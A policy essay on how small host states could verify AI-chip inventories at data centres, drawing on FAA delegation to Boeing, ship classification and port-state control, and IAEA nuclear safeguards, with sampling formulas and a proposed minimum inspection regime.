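As a penalty, a weak agency could have the state withhold an approval the operator needs anyway, such as its next grid connection or import permit, until the operator's filing is up to date. The operator would then have to approach the agency, and the agency would not have to pursue it through the courts. But this would only ensure that the operator files something. The agency would still need people who can tell whether the filing is true, and the European scheme does not show how to manage without them.

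## Private inspectors at Boeing and on ships under weak flag states

Aircraft and ship regulators have been short of expert staff for decades and have coped mostly by letting private inspectors act for the state. In the United States, Boeing employees approve much of the company's work on behalf of the aviation regulator. Many small states let organisations paid by shipowners inspect the ships that fly their flags. Both arrangements have failed badly, but the countries that ships visit also inspect them, using inspectors who do not depend on the shipowner.

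### How Boeing employees act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve a new aircraft's design and manufacture before an airline can use it. US law lets the agency delegate this work, and since 2005 it has done so through the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. The FAA authorises a company to set up a unit of its own employees, who check whether designs, test results and finished parts meet the FAA's rules. Their approval counts as the FAA's, though the company still pays them.

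The FAA intended to delegate the certification of low-risk, well-understood designs and keep new or safety-critical ones for its own engineers. But in many cases the delegates did more than 90% of the certification work, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Staffing figures for the Boeing unit come from a weak source, the pilots' forum discussion *Inspector General report says Boeing shielded key 737 Max details from FAA* (2020). Participants compared 42 FAA overseers with about 1,500 authorised Boeing employees, or roughly 36 per official. One participant called the comparison misleading because the 1,500 worked across the whole company, only a fraction of them on the 737 MAX, and many did routine tasks. Even at half that ratio, the officials could have looked closely at only a small part of the work.

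The transport department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its internal watchdog, had warned about the programme years earlier. Department of Transportation OIG (2011) found that companies chose the delegates and that only three of the five FAA offices its auditors visited had checked candidates' past performance in an agency database. Department of Transportation OIG (2015) found that the FAA had overseen just 4% of the delegates at parts suppliers in the 2014 financial year.

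### What investigators found after the 737 MAX crashes

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. In one of Boeing's simulator tests, a pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and had considered the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had withheld this from the FAA.

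Some of Boeing's delegates knew about safety problems and raised them inside the company. The committee found several cases in which they did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% of the delegates said they had experienced "undue pressure".

In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The report also found that Boeing's structure did not ensure that delegates were independent enough. According to World of Aviation, the auditors confirmed that the same engineer had sometimes worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA.

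The House committee described the FAA's behaviour as regulatory capture. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote its report, so some caution is reasonable, but a 2020 survey of the FAA's own aircraft-certification staff supports it: 56% believed that outside influence on the agency was too strong and affected safety. Having experts inside the agency was not enough when managers did not back them. In at least two cases, senior FAA managers overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour, once over a rudder cable on the MAX and once over lightning protection on the 787.

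A cloud operator's inventory manager who found chips missing could likewise tell only her superior without breaking any rule. A host state that relied on her records would have to require her to report missing chips directly to the regulator, and protect her job if she did.

### What the reform law and later audits changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA the power to approve each new delegate from 2022 and ordered an outside panel to review Boeing's programme. The act also allowed larger fines for pressuring delegates, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

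Earlier penalties had been small. Boeing paid $12 million when it settled a series of enforcement cases in 2015, about equal to five hours of its gross profit in 2018. It later paid $1.21 million to settle two more cases, both involving alleged pressure on delegates.

The reforms had mixed results. In November 2021, the FAA complained to Boeing that some engineers the company had appointed as delegates had no direct experience of certification or didn't know the technical requirements, HeraldNet reported. The outside panel finished its work in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* credited Boeing with a new management structure that made retaliation against delegates harder, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking used to choose employees for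 unpaid leave.

A month before the panel finished its work, the cover over an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, about two months after Boeing delivered the aircraft. Department of Transportation OIG (2024) then examined how the FAA supervised Boeing's factories and judged its oversight of the 737 and 787 production lines "not effective", according to FLYING's *DOT Audit*. Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024) reported that the FAA had carried out more audits than required at these factories and at suppliers from 2021 to 2023. A host state could likewise meet a target for the number of data centres visited and learn very little if its inspectors looked at the wrong things.

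The FAA's most forceful measure was to withdraw Boeing's power to issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft and have its own inspectors issue them. The auditors wanted measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before it regained the power, and the FAA agreed to set them by 30 September 2025, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee. The FAA could do this only because it had inspectors. A ministry without any could threaten to stop relying on an operator's records, but it would have nothing to replace them with.

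### Whether a regulator could employ the experts itself

Defenders of delegation argue that no regulator could employ all the experts it would need. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for this reason, and a manufacturer's engineers usually know its products better than any outsider. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing* lists recruiting, keeping and training inspectors among the FAA's continuing difficulties. The leaders of the House Transportation Committee (2020), arguing for reform, quoted a Boeing employee who had written in 2015 that FAA officials at a presentation on the MAX were "like dogs watching T.V." They meant this as criticism of the agency, but it also supports the case for delegation, because officials who cannot follow a presentation on an aircraft are unlikely to be able to certify it themselves.

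This is a good reason to use Boeing's engineers, but not to let Boeing choose them, set their pay and control what they report. Before the crashes, the delegates had some of the knowledge the FAA needed, but the FAA did not receive it.

The defence is even weaker for a chip registry. Judging flight-control software takes years of training, but an official could probably learn in a few days to check serial numbers against a list. The host state needs outside expertise mainly for harder tasks, such as interpreting telemetry or working out who really controls a customer.

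### How a small flag state certifies a ship

A ship's flag state is the country that registers it. International law makes that country responsible for the ship's safety wherever it sails. Many small states have large registers and few surveyors, so they authorise classification societies to inspect the ships and issue the certificates.

Classification societies set technical standards for hulls and machinery and certify the ships that meet them. One of the largest, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), is a not-for-profit corporation founded in 1862. The US Second Circuit appeals court's judgment in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012) describes how ABS inspects ships. Every five years, its surveyors inspect the inside of the hull and measure the thickness of the steel with ultrasound. They do less thorough surveys each year and halfway through the cycle. They usually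 check compliance with the flag state's legal requirements on the same visit. If they find too much corrosion, the owner has to repair it or risk losing the certificate.

The shipowner pays for the survey and can move the ship to another classification society. A surveyor who insists on expensive repairs may therefore lose his employer a customer, while one who passes an unsound ship will probably face no consequences unless something goes wrong. Societies do have reputations to protect, and so do the accounting firms that cloud operators pay for SOC 2 reports.

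### The *Erika* and the *Prestige*

The *Erika*, a tanker built in 1975, sailed under the Maltese flag. A Maltese company owned it, a company in the Bahamas managed it commercially, and a third, Panship, was responsible for its maintenance and certificates. RINA, an Italian classification society, certified it. On 11 December 1999 its hull failed in bad weather in the Bay of Biscay with 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on board. It sank the next day, and the oil polluted several hundred kilometres of coastline, according to a summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments.

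According to the insurer ITIC, experts appointed by the French courts blamed severe corrosion in the ballast tanks and concluded that RINA should have detected it during its 1999 surveys. RINA said it believed it had acted correctly, but MarineLink reported that RINA had not gathered information on eight sister ships that had suffered structural problems.

The French oil company Total, which had chartered the ship, had its own procedure for checking tankers, and the courts found that it would have discovered the *Erika*'s weaknesses if it had followed this procedure properly. So two private checks failed. Both RINA and Total had a commercial interest in the ship sailing, much as cloud operators and chip manufacturers have a commercial interest in chips being used.

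In September 2012, almost 13 years after the sinking, France's highest court upheld four criminal convictions for pollution. IOPC Funds (2019), which represents the international funds that compensate oil spill victims, lists those convicted as the owner's representative, Panship's president, RINA and Total. The courts awarded €203.8 million in damages, of which IOPC Funds attributes €165.4 million to material damage and only €4.3 million to purely ecological damage. The defendants were jointly and severally liable, so a claimant could demand the full amount owed from any one of them.

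RINA had also claimed states' immunity in foreign courts, because it had acted on Malta's behalf. The claim failed partly because RINA had taken part in the early proceedings without raising it. A host state that authorises private inspectors should decide in advance whether they share its immunity, or an injured party may have no one to sue.

Spain had less success with the *Prestige*, an old tanker that sank off its coast in November 2002. ABS had completed the ship's last five-yearly survey 18 months earlier. Spain sued ABS in New York, arguing that coastal states cannot inspect every passing ship and have to rely on classification societies. But it conceded that the societies should be exempt from liability for ordinary negligence, so it had to prove that ABS had been reckless. In August 2012, less than a month before the French ruling, the Second Circuit held that Spain did not have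 enough evidence of recklessness. The court did not decide whether ABS owed Spain any duty.

The judges' account of the facts still reflects badly on ABS. After the *Erika* sank, ABS called for stricter surveys and said they were needed "immediately". The other leading societies did not agree in time, and ABS did not introduce the changes alone. The judges don't explain why, but ABS may have worried that owners would move to a society with easier surveys. ABS also announced a review of 900 ships more than 20 years old but never meaningfully carried it out.

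Liability is therefore a slow and uncertain way to discipline a private inspector. It would probably work even less well for chips, because the host state may never find out that an inspector missed 500 diverted chips, whereas serious corrosion missed by a ship surveyor may lead to a visible oil spill.

### Inspection by the countries a ship visits

When a foreign ship enters a country's port, that country's officials can board it, check its certificates and condition, and detain it until the owner repairs serious defects. This is called port-state control, and it means the country does not have to trust the flag state or the classification society. In Europe and Canada, 27 maritime authorities coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU).

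In 2025 these authorities carried out 16,474 inspections, according to the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). They found defects in 60% of them and detained the ship in 688 cases, or 4.18%, up from about 3% in 2019. They also banned ships from their ports 19 times, up from 15 in 2024. Inspectors select ships partly by risk, so these percentages do not represent the world's fleet.

The Paris MoU uses the results to rank flags over three years, provided that a flag has had at least 30 inspections. It calculates two limits:

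*B = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))*

*W = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))*

Here *N* is the number of inspections, *p* is a tolerated detention rate of 7%, and *z* is 1.645, for 95% certainty. A flag with more than *B* detentions goes on the Black List, one with fewer than *W* on the White List, and the rest on the Grey List. Cameroon's ships had 138 inspections and 44 detentions. *Np* is therefore 9.66 and *B* is 9.66 + 0.5 + 4.93, or about 15, which puts Cameroon on the Black List.

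| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | *W* | *B* | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta (the *Erika*'s flag) | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | 229 | 280 | White |
| Bahamas (the *Prestige*'s flag) | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% | 95 | 130 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 369 | 433 | White |
| Sierra Leone | 172 | 10 | 5.8% | 6 | 18 | Grey |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 4 | 15 | Black |

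Panama and Sierra Leone had almost the same detention rate but are on different lists, because Sierra Leone's 172 inspections are too few to show with confidence that its true rate is below 7%. The standard is also lenient, since Panama made the White List, along with 39 other flags, with a rate well above the average of about 4%.

A similar ranking of classification societies uses a stricter yardstick of 2% and counts only detentions for which the inspectors hold the society responsible. In 2018, they attributed 97 of 566 detentions to societies, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*. From 2023 to 2025, ABS had 5 such detentions in 6,270 inspections and RINA had 25 in 6,878, which put both in the top category. Small societies listed together as "Other" had 35 in 342.

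According to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern in Paris MoU* (2026), the latest rankings have helped determine each ship's risk profile since July 2026. A riskier ship can expect more inspections, so an owner who picks a lenient society may save on repairs but lose days in port. Port-state control therefore gives owners a reason to prefer a strict inspector, even though they pay for the survey.

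Some ships escape this system. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, and reports a rise in false flags and forged certificates.

### Who pays, who can dismiss and who else may look

| | Boeing's delegates | Classification societies | Port-state inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Boeing | The shipowner | The port state |
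| Who can dismiss them? | Boeing, and the FAA can withdraw the delegation | The shipowner can change society, and the flag state can withdraw its authorisation | Only the port state |
| Who else may look? | The FAA and foreign aviation authorities | The flag state, charterers and port states | Inspectors at the next port |
| What is published? | Mainly audits and inquiries, often after an accident | A ranking based on detentions | Results for each ship, and rankings of flags and societies |

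Who pays an inspector is important, but it is not the only factor. Shipowners still pay ABS and RINA, and both now do well in the Paris ranking. The ranking cannot prove that outside inspections improved their work, but both societies know that an official whom the shipowner cannot dismiss may check that work at the next port.

Aviation also has outside checks. Many countries grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, but only after the second crash. Foreign authorities had relied heavily on the FAA's certification, so they had little information of their own until the accidents.

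Even with a small budget, a host state could make operators pay for inspections without letting them choose or dismiss the inspectors. It could charge operators a fee for each registered chip, use the money to hire inspection firms, and assign the firms to sites itself. The state should also rotate the firms, since one that inspected the same operator for ten years might come to depend on that operator.

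Publishing results would cost even less. The Paris MoU lets anyone look up a ship's inspections or download the whole dataset, whereas the EU made its figures for individual data centres confidential. A host state could publish each operator's number of inspections, the share of entries with errors and how long corrections took, without revealing where any chip is. Investors and chip suppliers could then press a careless operator to improve, even if the regulator was reluctant to.

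### Data centres do not call at foreign ports

Port-state control works because ships have to come to the inspectors. A tanker from a lenient registry still has to unload somewhere, and the country where it unloads has its own coast to protect. A data centre stays in the host state, which is in effect both the flag state and the port state. If that state avoids inspections for fear of losing investment, the data centre won't pass through a stricter country that could inspect it.

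The exporting state has a stronger motive than the host state to look for diverted chips, but its officials normally need the host state's consent to inspect a building there. Customs checks are the closest equivalent to port inspections of ships, but chips may not pass through customs again for years.

Detention is also harder to copy. Holding a ship in port mostly hurts its owner and the owners of its cargo. Switching off a data centre could interrupt banks and hospitals that had nothing to do with the missing chips, so a small state would hesitate. The state could more easily delay the operator's next chip import.

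Host states could try to provide the missing outside inspection by agreeing to send officials to one another's data centres. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, for example, could use the same checklist and publish joint results for each operator. Pooling inspections would also make the rankings more reliable. A country that inspected each of its ten data centres once a year would have only 30 inspections after three years. That is the Paris minimum for ranking a single flag, and the country would have to divide those inspections among several operators.

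But a port state can board a foreign ship without asking its flag state, whereas an Indonesian inspector could enter a Malaysian data centre only as long as Malaysia allowed it. The agreement would be weakest when a government had something to hide, unless leaving it brought a penalty, such as slower US approval of the country's chip imports.

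## How an inspector could test an operator's inventory

An inspector at a data centre with 10,000 servers has to begin with the operator's list, because nobody else has a full one. Nuclear inspectors have for decades used operators' records to decide where to look, and then measured some of the material themselves.

### How nuclear inspectors use the books

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its agreements with these countries follow a template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Each country keeps accounts of the nuclear material at each plant and reports any change to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. If the country suspects a loss above an agreed size, it must report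 the loss without delay.

The IAEA must make "full use" of the country's accounts and avoid duplicating the work behind them, but it must also take its own measurements. Its inspectors may test the calibration of the plant's instruments, use their own equipment and, if the country has agreed, put seals on containers.

The central calculation is a balance:

*U = S + A − R − P*

An inspector can take the stock at the last physical count, add the additions since then, subtract the removals, and compare the result with a new count. Any shortfall is the "material unaccounted for". Suppose a country had 40,000 AI chips in January, imported 12,000 during the year, exported 1,500 and scrapped 500. Its books should show 50,000. If a count finds 49,400, then 600 are unaccounted for. If a count finds more than 50,000, some chips probably entered the country without a declaration.

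A chip registry is in one respect easier to verify than a nuclear account, because chips come in whole units with serial numbers. An inspector can identify the 600 missing chips and ask about each one, whereas a small difference in a uranium powder inventory may be only measurement error.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes two ways of cheating that would also work with chips. An operator can remove material and leave the records unchanged, in which case only measuring the containers will expose the theft. The alleged replicas in the Super Micro case would have worked this way. An operator can also invent or inflate discards until the records balance. If the operator wrote off the 600 missing chips as scrap, *U* would be zero. A host state should therefore make operators keep scrapped chips until an inspector has seen all of them, or at least a random sample.

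When the IAEA decides how often to inspect, it considers how independent the plant operators are of the national accounting system. A chip registry copied from Microsoft's or Oracle's inventory would do badly on this criterion, since the operator's list and the state's list would be the same. By the IAEA's standards, it would need more inspection than a registry the state had compiled itself.

Another body's inspection results are a poor substitute for the regulator's own checks. *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that South Korea's national inspectors used to adopt the results of the IAEA's on-site inspections. An amended national rule now requires them to verify the location, quantity and composition of items on site. A host state that filled in "date of last check" from visits by Nvidia or the Commerce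 Department would be adopting the practice South Korea gave up.

### When operators' instruments count as evidence

Nuclear plants contain expensive measuring equipment that the IAEA would rather share than buy again. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, describe the conditions. The IAEA assumes an adversary with the resources of a national government, who knows everything about the instrument except its passwords and secret keys and can make exact copies of its casing. Before it relies on a shared instrument, several things have to happen:

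1. Experts look for ways to cheat the instrument in the place where it will operate.
2. The sensor and its cables go into a casing that shows if anyone has opened it. An IAEA seal or a joint seal keeps the operator out unless the IAEA is present.
3. The instrument signs its readings cryptographically before the operator could alter them. The signature shows which sensor took a reading and when.
4. The operator declares its own figure before it sees the instrument's. Otherwise it could adjust the declaration to take advantage of measurement errors.
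5. The IAEA approves and installs any software updates.

Data from an operator's equipment that doesn't meet these conditions can still help the IAEA check whether other information is consistent. The data becomes stronger evidence only if extra measures show that it is authentic.

Tolk and Zendel acknowledge that these protections frustrate plant operators, who ask why the IAEA doesn't trust them. They answer that such trust would often let operators alter the equipment or the data. Without the protections, they add, an inspector asked whether anyone has tampered with the data can honestly answer only "I don't know".

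A cloud operator's asset inventory, access logs and ordinary telemetry are useful mainly for checking against one another, because the operator's staff control the software that produces them. An inspector can use a door log to challenge an inventory entry, but agreement between the two would not prove that the chips exist.

Signed readings from Nvidia's chips are harder for the operator to fake, because the signing key is inside the chip. But the operator installs the software that collects the readings, so the regulator would need to know that the operator can't change them before the chip signs them. Tolk and Zendel also warn that adding such protections to finished equipment is expensive and sometimes impossible, so a host state that wants sealed power meters should ask for them when the operator applies to build.

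### How many entries to check

Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that governments were regulating AI without practical means such as robust spot checks. A spot check can cover far fewer items than a full count, and an inspector can calculate the number needed with a standard formula.

Suppose *r* of the *N* entries on a list are false, and an inspector checks *n* entries at random. Any one false entry escapes with a probability of 1 − *n/N*, so all *r* of them escape with a probability of roughly (1 − *n/N*)^*r*. If β is the chance of missing them all that she is willing to accept, she can solve for *n*:

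*n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r))*

For a list of 10,000 servers, the approximate results are:

| False entries | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one (β = 0.05) | Checks for an 80% chance (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 16 |
| 100 | 295 | 160 |
| 10 | 2,590 | 1,490 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 8,000 |

An inspector needs far more checks to find a small fraud than a large one. The IAEA uses this formula for items that are missing most or all of their material, and its inspectors could calculate it on pocket calculators in the 1990s. It slightly overstates the number of checks needed, because each check of a true entry makes the remaining entries a little more likely to be false. Two IAEA statisticians, Krieger and Burr, found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the exact method never saves more than three checks in cases relevant to nuclear safeguards, so a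 small agency can safely use the simple version.

The inspector has to decide how large a fraud she needs to catch. The IAEA sets *r* at the number of items someone would have to divert to get a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for a bomb. Chips have no agreed equivalent. A host state could borrow the limit in the American remote-access rule, 12 million TPP, or about 95 servers with eight H100s each. With *r* set at 95, the inspector would need to make about 310 checks.

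An inspector needs almost as many checks in a country with few servers as in one with many. If 1% of the entries are false, she needs about 260 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one in a list of 1,000 servers, 295 for 10,000 and 300 for 100,000. She can split the checks between visits. If she makes 160 checks on each of two visits six months apart, each visit has a 20% chance of missing all 100 false entries in a list of 10,000, so the chance that both miss them is 4%. This assumes that she draws a fresh sample each time and that the same entries stay false. Spreading out the checks also forces the operator to keep up the deception for longer.

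The formula counts finding even one false entry as a success, but an honest operator's list would also contain some false entries if repairs went unrecorded. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips in which technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a sample of 295 servers with eight chips each would contain about 11 replacements after a year. The operator should update the list before the inspector draws the sample and have its repair tickets ready.

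### Choosing the machines and making them compute

The order of events matters as much as the sample size. The operator should submit its list before the inspector uses her own software to draw the sample. This follows the IAEA's rule about declaring before seeing the data. She should reveal the chosen servers on site, a few at a time, so that nobody can prepare them.

The inspector's sample has to cover every site on the list. If an operator has five data centres and she visits one, she learns nothing about the other four. The operator could also move servers from one site to the next ahead of her. She could prevent this by sending colleagues to several sites on the same day, or by demanding a signed reading from every listed chip in the same minute.

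Nuclear inspectors give 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and a week's notice at most of the others, and may make some routine inspections unannounced. Nuclear material is hard to move quickly, but a lorry could bring a rack of servers across a city overnight. For chips, a host state should therefore probably make some smaller visits without notice, but announce the main annual count because the operator has to provide technicians.

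At each chosen server, the inspector would:

1. Compare the serial numbers with the list and look for signs that someone has replaced a label.
2. Have a technician disconnect the server from the network and connect her laptop to it directly.
3. Send each chip a random number she has just generated, and check the signature on its reply.
4. Have the chip do a short calculation whose answer she can check, and time it.

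Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check serial numbers first, then have powered-on chips sign a random number to confirm the result. Disconnecting the network would prevent a replica from passing the number to a real chip elsewhere and relaying the reply. They also want inspectors to test that the equipment works. A timed calculation would help catch a weaker chip in the wrong casing, since an H100 is roughly three times as fast as an A100 on the same 16-bit work.

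INFCIRC/153 forbids inspectors to operate a plant themselves, so they have to ask its staff to do it. Data centres should have the same rule. A technician can move the customer's job to another server before the test, and the inspector never needs to log in to the customer's account.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a test that needs no visit. The US government would pick a serial number at random and give the chip's owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby embassy or trade office, with a replacement on loan if necessary. A host state could have chips sent to a ministry instead. They rate the method as highly effective, but this rating is their judgment and isn't based on a trial. The method suits American purposes better than Malaysian ones, because an owner could keep a chip in Singapore and still drive it to Johor within 48 hours.

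Live video is another option for remote sites. An auditor chooses a rack and has staff go to it and open a server or hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate this lower than a visit, partly because software can now generate convincing fake video in real time. For a small agency, it may still be a good way to follow up a minor discrepancy.

### Looking for chips that are not on the list

A sample drawn from the list can show whether the listed servers exist, but not whether the list omits any. The IAEA's routine inspections of declared sites in Iraq failed to reveal a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Avellar and Grunewald attribute this partly to the agency's heavy reliance on inspecting individual facilities. The IAEA has since drawn on a much wider range of information about each country.

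Inside a data centre, the inspector can reverse the test by picking positions at random from the floor plan, including racks marked as empty and storeroom shelves, and looking up whatever she finds there in the operator's inventory. The same formula applies, with *N* as the number of servers on the floor and *r* as the number that are unlisted. If 100 of 10,000 are unlisted, 295 picks give her a 95% chance of finding at least one.

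An inspector can test an inventory only in the rooms she knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design, including visits during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. A host state already has to approve the building plans, and an official who visits before the racks are installed can compare the rooms with those plans more easily than one who comes later and needs an escort.

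Beyond the building, completeness depends on comparing the list with records that someone else keeps.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs entries | Host state | Imported chips that no operator has registered | Chips imported under a false description |
| Shipment records | Manufacturers and server builders | Chips sent to the country that are not on the list | Chips resold since, and other makers' chips |
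| Electricity use | Grid company | A large unlisted hall | Chips that are switched off, and sites with their own generators |
| Satellite and infrared images | Image companies, foreign governments | An undeclared data centre | Extra racks inside a declared building |
| Customers' bills | Operator | More chip time sold than the listed chips could supply | Idle chips and the operator's own use |

Customs entries are the best place to start because the host state controls them. INFCIRC/153 requires a country to notify the IAEA before a large shipment of nuclear material arrives, so that inspectors can identify it when the recipient unpacks it. The inspection must not delay the unpacking. A chip law could copy this by having the importer send the serial numbers in advance and an official scan some of the boxes as staff open them.

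Manufacturers' records are hard to use because Nvidia sells chips directly, through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and through a few large distributors that supply many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following every chip through this network is not feasible, and that document checks work best for direct sales. Export filings give cumulative shipments, so they don't show what is at a site today. American record-keeping law does not generally require inventory logs now that the Data Center Validated End User programme has ended.

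Satellites are probably more useful to foreign governments than to the host state, which can send someone to look at a suspicious building. They may still help a small agency in a large country, especially when combined with news reports, social media posts and announcements from suppliers of cooling equipment or generators.

An inspector can check for missing entries by comparing the operator's invoices with its chip list. An operator with 80,000 listed chips can sell at most 80,000 × 8,760, or about 701 million, chip-hours a year. If its invoices for the year total 735 million, it must have at least 3,900 unlisted chips, or its invoices are wrong. The test fails if many listed chips are idle, because the operator can then sell time on unlisted chips without exceeding the limit.

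The same invoices can also help identify who uses the chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report the computing done for each customer twice a year and check that the customers' figures add up to the total billed. This would catch a customer missing from the report, but not one who secretly rents through a reseller.

### What electricity use can show

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing a data centre's expected power draw, calculated from the type and number of its chips, with the actual draw. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kW at full load. For 10,000 servers:

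*10,000 × 10 kW = 100 MW*

If the grid company's meter shows that the servers alone draw 120 MW, the site may have about 2,000 more servers than the operator has listed. The reading is strong evidence because it does not pass through the operator's software.

The method is much weaker at detecting small numbers of unlisted servers. At a 100 MW site, a 1% error is 1 MW, enough to hide 100 servers. In the Johor example, a cluster of that size was just over the American limit for restricted customers. A site could therefore pass a very accurate power check and still have an unlisted cluster of the size that the US government most wants to find.

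In practice the error will usually be larger than 1%. Servers draw less when they are idle, so 100 MW could also supply 12,500 servers averaging 8 kW. The meter at the gate also counts the power used for cooling, which changes with the weather. If the inspector knows the average draw only to within 10%, she can't rule out 1,000 extra servers.

Separate meters for the computer rooms would remove the uncertainty about cooling. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes meters that could be added to existing hardware, would detect tampering and could show remotely that they had not been interrupted. Customers should find these easier to accept because they would record each chip's energy use but not what it was computing. A small agency could start with ordinary sealed meters for each hall.

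Power readings are probably most useful for deciding which site to inspect next. If one site draws 20% more power per listed server than similar sites, inspectors should make their first unannounced visit there. They should also visit sites with unusually low readings, because replica servers draw no power.

### A minimum arrangement for a small agency

An agency with few specialists can't run all these tests everywhere. It could manage with six things, most of which depend more on the law than on staff.

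1. A statute lets inspectors enter any building that holds AI chips, including warehouses and leased halls, with or without notice. It applies to landlords and tenants as well as to the cloud company.
2. Every operator sends the registry's fields each month in the same format, with one row for each chip and a reference number for the customer.
3. Someone outside the operator's control keeps a dated copy of every list.
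4. The state appoints the auditor, decides which sites it visits and pays it from a fee on registered chips.
5. Neighbouring countries share a team of inspectors and their equipment.
6. The law sets penalties for false entries, and higher ones for chips left off the list.

Access and a copy of the inventory held outside the operator should come first. Without access the agency can't test anything, and without the copy an operator could correct its list after learning which servers the inspector had chosen. The agency also needs the copy to calculate the yearly balance, because it has to know what the operator claimed 12 months earlier. INFCIRC/153 requires nuclear records to be kept for at least five years, which seems a sensible minimum for chip records too.

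A state-appointed auditor would be new in this field. Avellar and Grunewald want accredited private auditors to help the understaffed BIS, but no accreditation system exists yet. They would also let exporters' own compliance teams do some of the checks, which a host state trying to reduce its dependence on operators should not copy.

There are good precedents for countries sharing inspectors. Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency in 1991 to check the nuclear material in both countries, and the European Commission runs a regional inspection system for the members of Euratom, Europe's nuclear community. From 1992, the IAEA and Euratom used common equipment and scheduled inspections together, though the IAEA could still verify independently. South-East Asian countries that agreed to inspect one another's data centres could similarly buy one set of test equipment and train one team.

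Penalties have to account for the chance that the agency never finds the hidden servers. At the rent assumed for Johor, 100 unlisted servers would earn about $14 million a year. If the agency has a 20% chance of finding them, the fine has to exceed $70 million before hiding them loses money on average. A small state may struggle to collect that much from a global company, which is another reason to withhold import permits instead.

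### Whether operators' objections hold up

Operators have a good case on security, especially since a small ministry probably protects its computers less well than Microsoft. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also warns that even basic facts about location and capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information.

One compromise would be to follow the nuclear rules, under which the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must examine particularly sensitive design documents on the country's premises if the country asks. The state's copy could list each chip's serial number and building, while the rack map stayed at the site. The operator would deposit only a digital fingerprint of the map, which an inspector could use on arrival to confirm that nobody had changed it.

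Operators may also worry about who the inspectors are. Under INFCIRC/153, a country can reject a proposed inspector, but if repeated refusals impede inspections, the IAEA's board can take up the matter. The country can also send representatives to accompany inspectors, as long as this doesn't delay the inspectors. Cloud operators could have both rights, and the regulator could decide whether an objection to a particular inspector is reasonable.

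Customer privacy is a weaker objection to a chip count than to monitoring how chips are used, because reading a chip's identity and timing a test calculation do not require access to anyone's model or data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further. It calls for continuous on-site monitoring of chip use and for rerunning declared workloads to confirm what customers did. If inspectors could not be sure, the chips would have to be switched off. Privacy would be a serious obstacle to such a treaty, but a registry needs to record only which company rented which chips, and for what period.

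Customers may object to a government list that includes even their names. The monthly file could identify them by reference number, with the names in a separate file that the agency would open only to add up a corporate group's chips or investigate a case. Some customers would still prefer a country that doesn't collect names, and a host state has to decide whether it wants their business.

Inspections cost less than operators might claim. If each check takes ten minutes, an inspector who does 295 from the list and 295 from the floor needs about 98 hours, or 12 working days. Malaysia had 55 data-centre projects in operation in late 2026. If all were as large as the example, which they are not, the checks would take about 660 days a year. If travel and paperwork took as long again, the country would need about seven inspectors. At $100,000 each, they would cost about $700,000, slightly more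 than two AI servers.

Taking 590 servers out of service for an hour each would cost the operator less than $10,000 in lost rent, at $2 per chip per hour. The cost could be higher where thousands of chips are training one model together, because removing a single server can interrupt the whole job. To limit the loss, the inspector could wait until the job next saves its progress, or the operator could substitute a spare server while the inspector watches.

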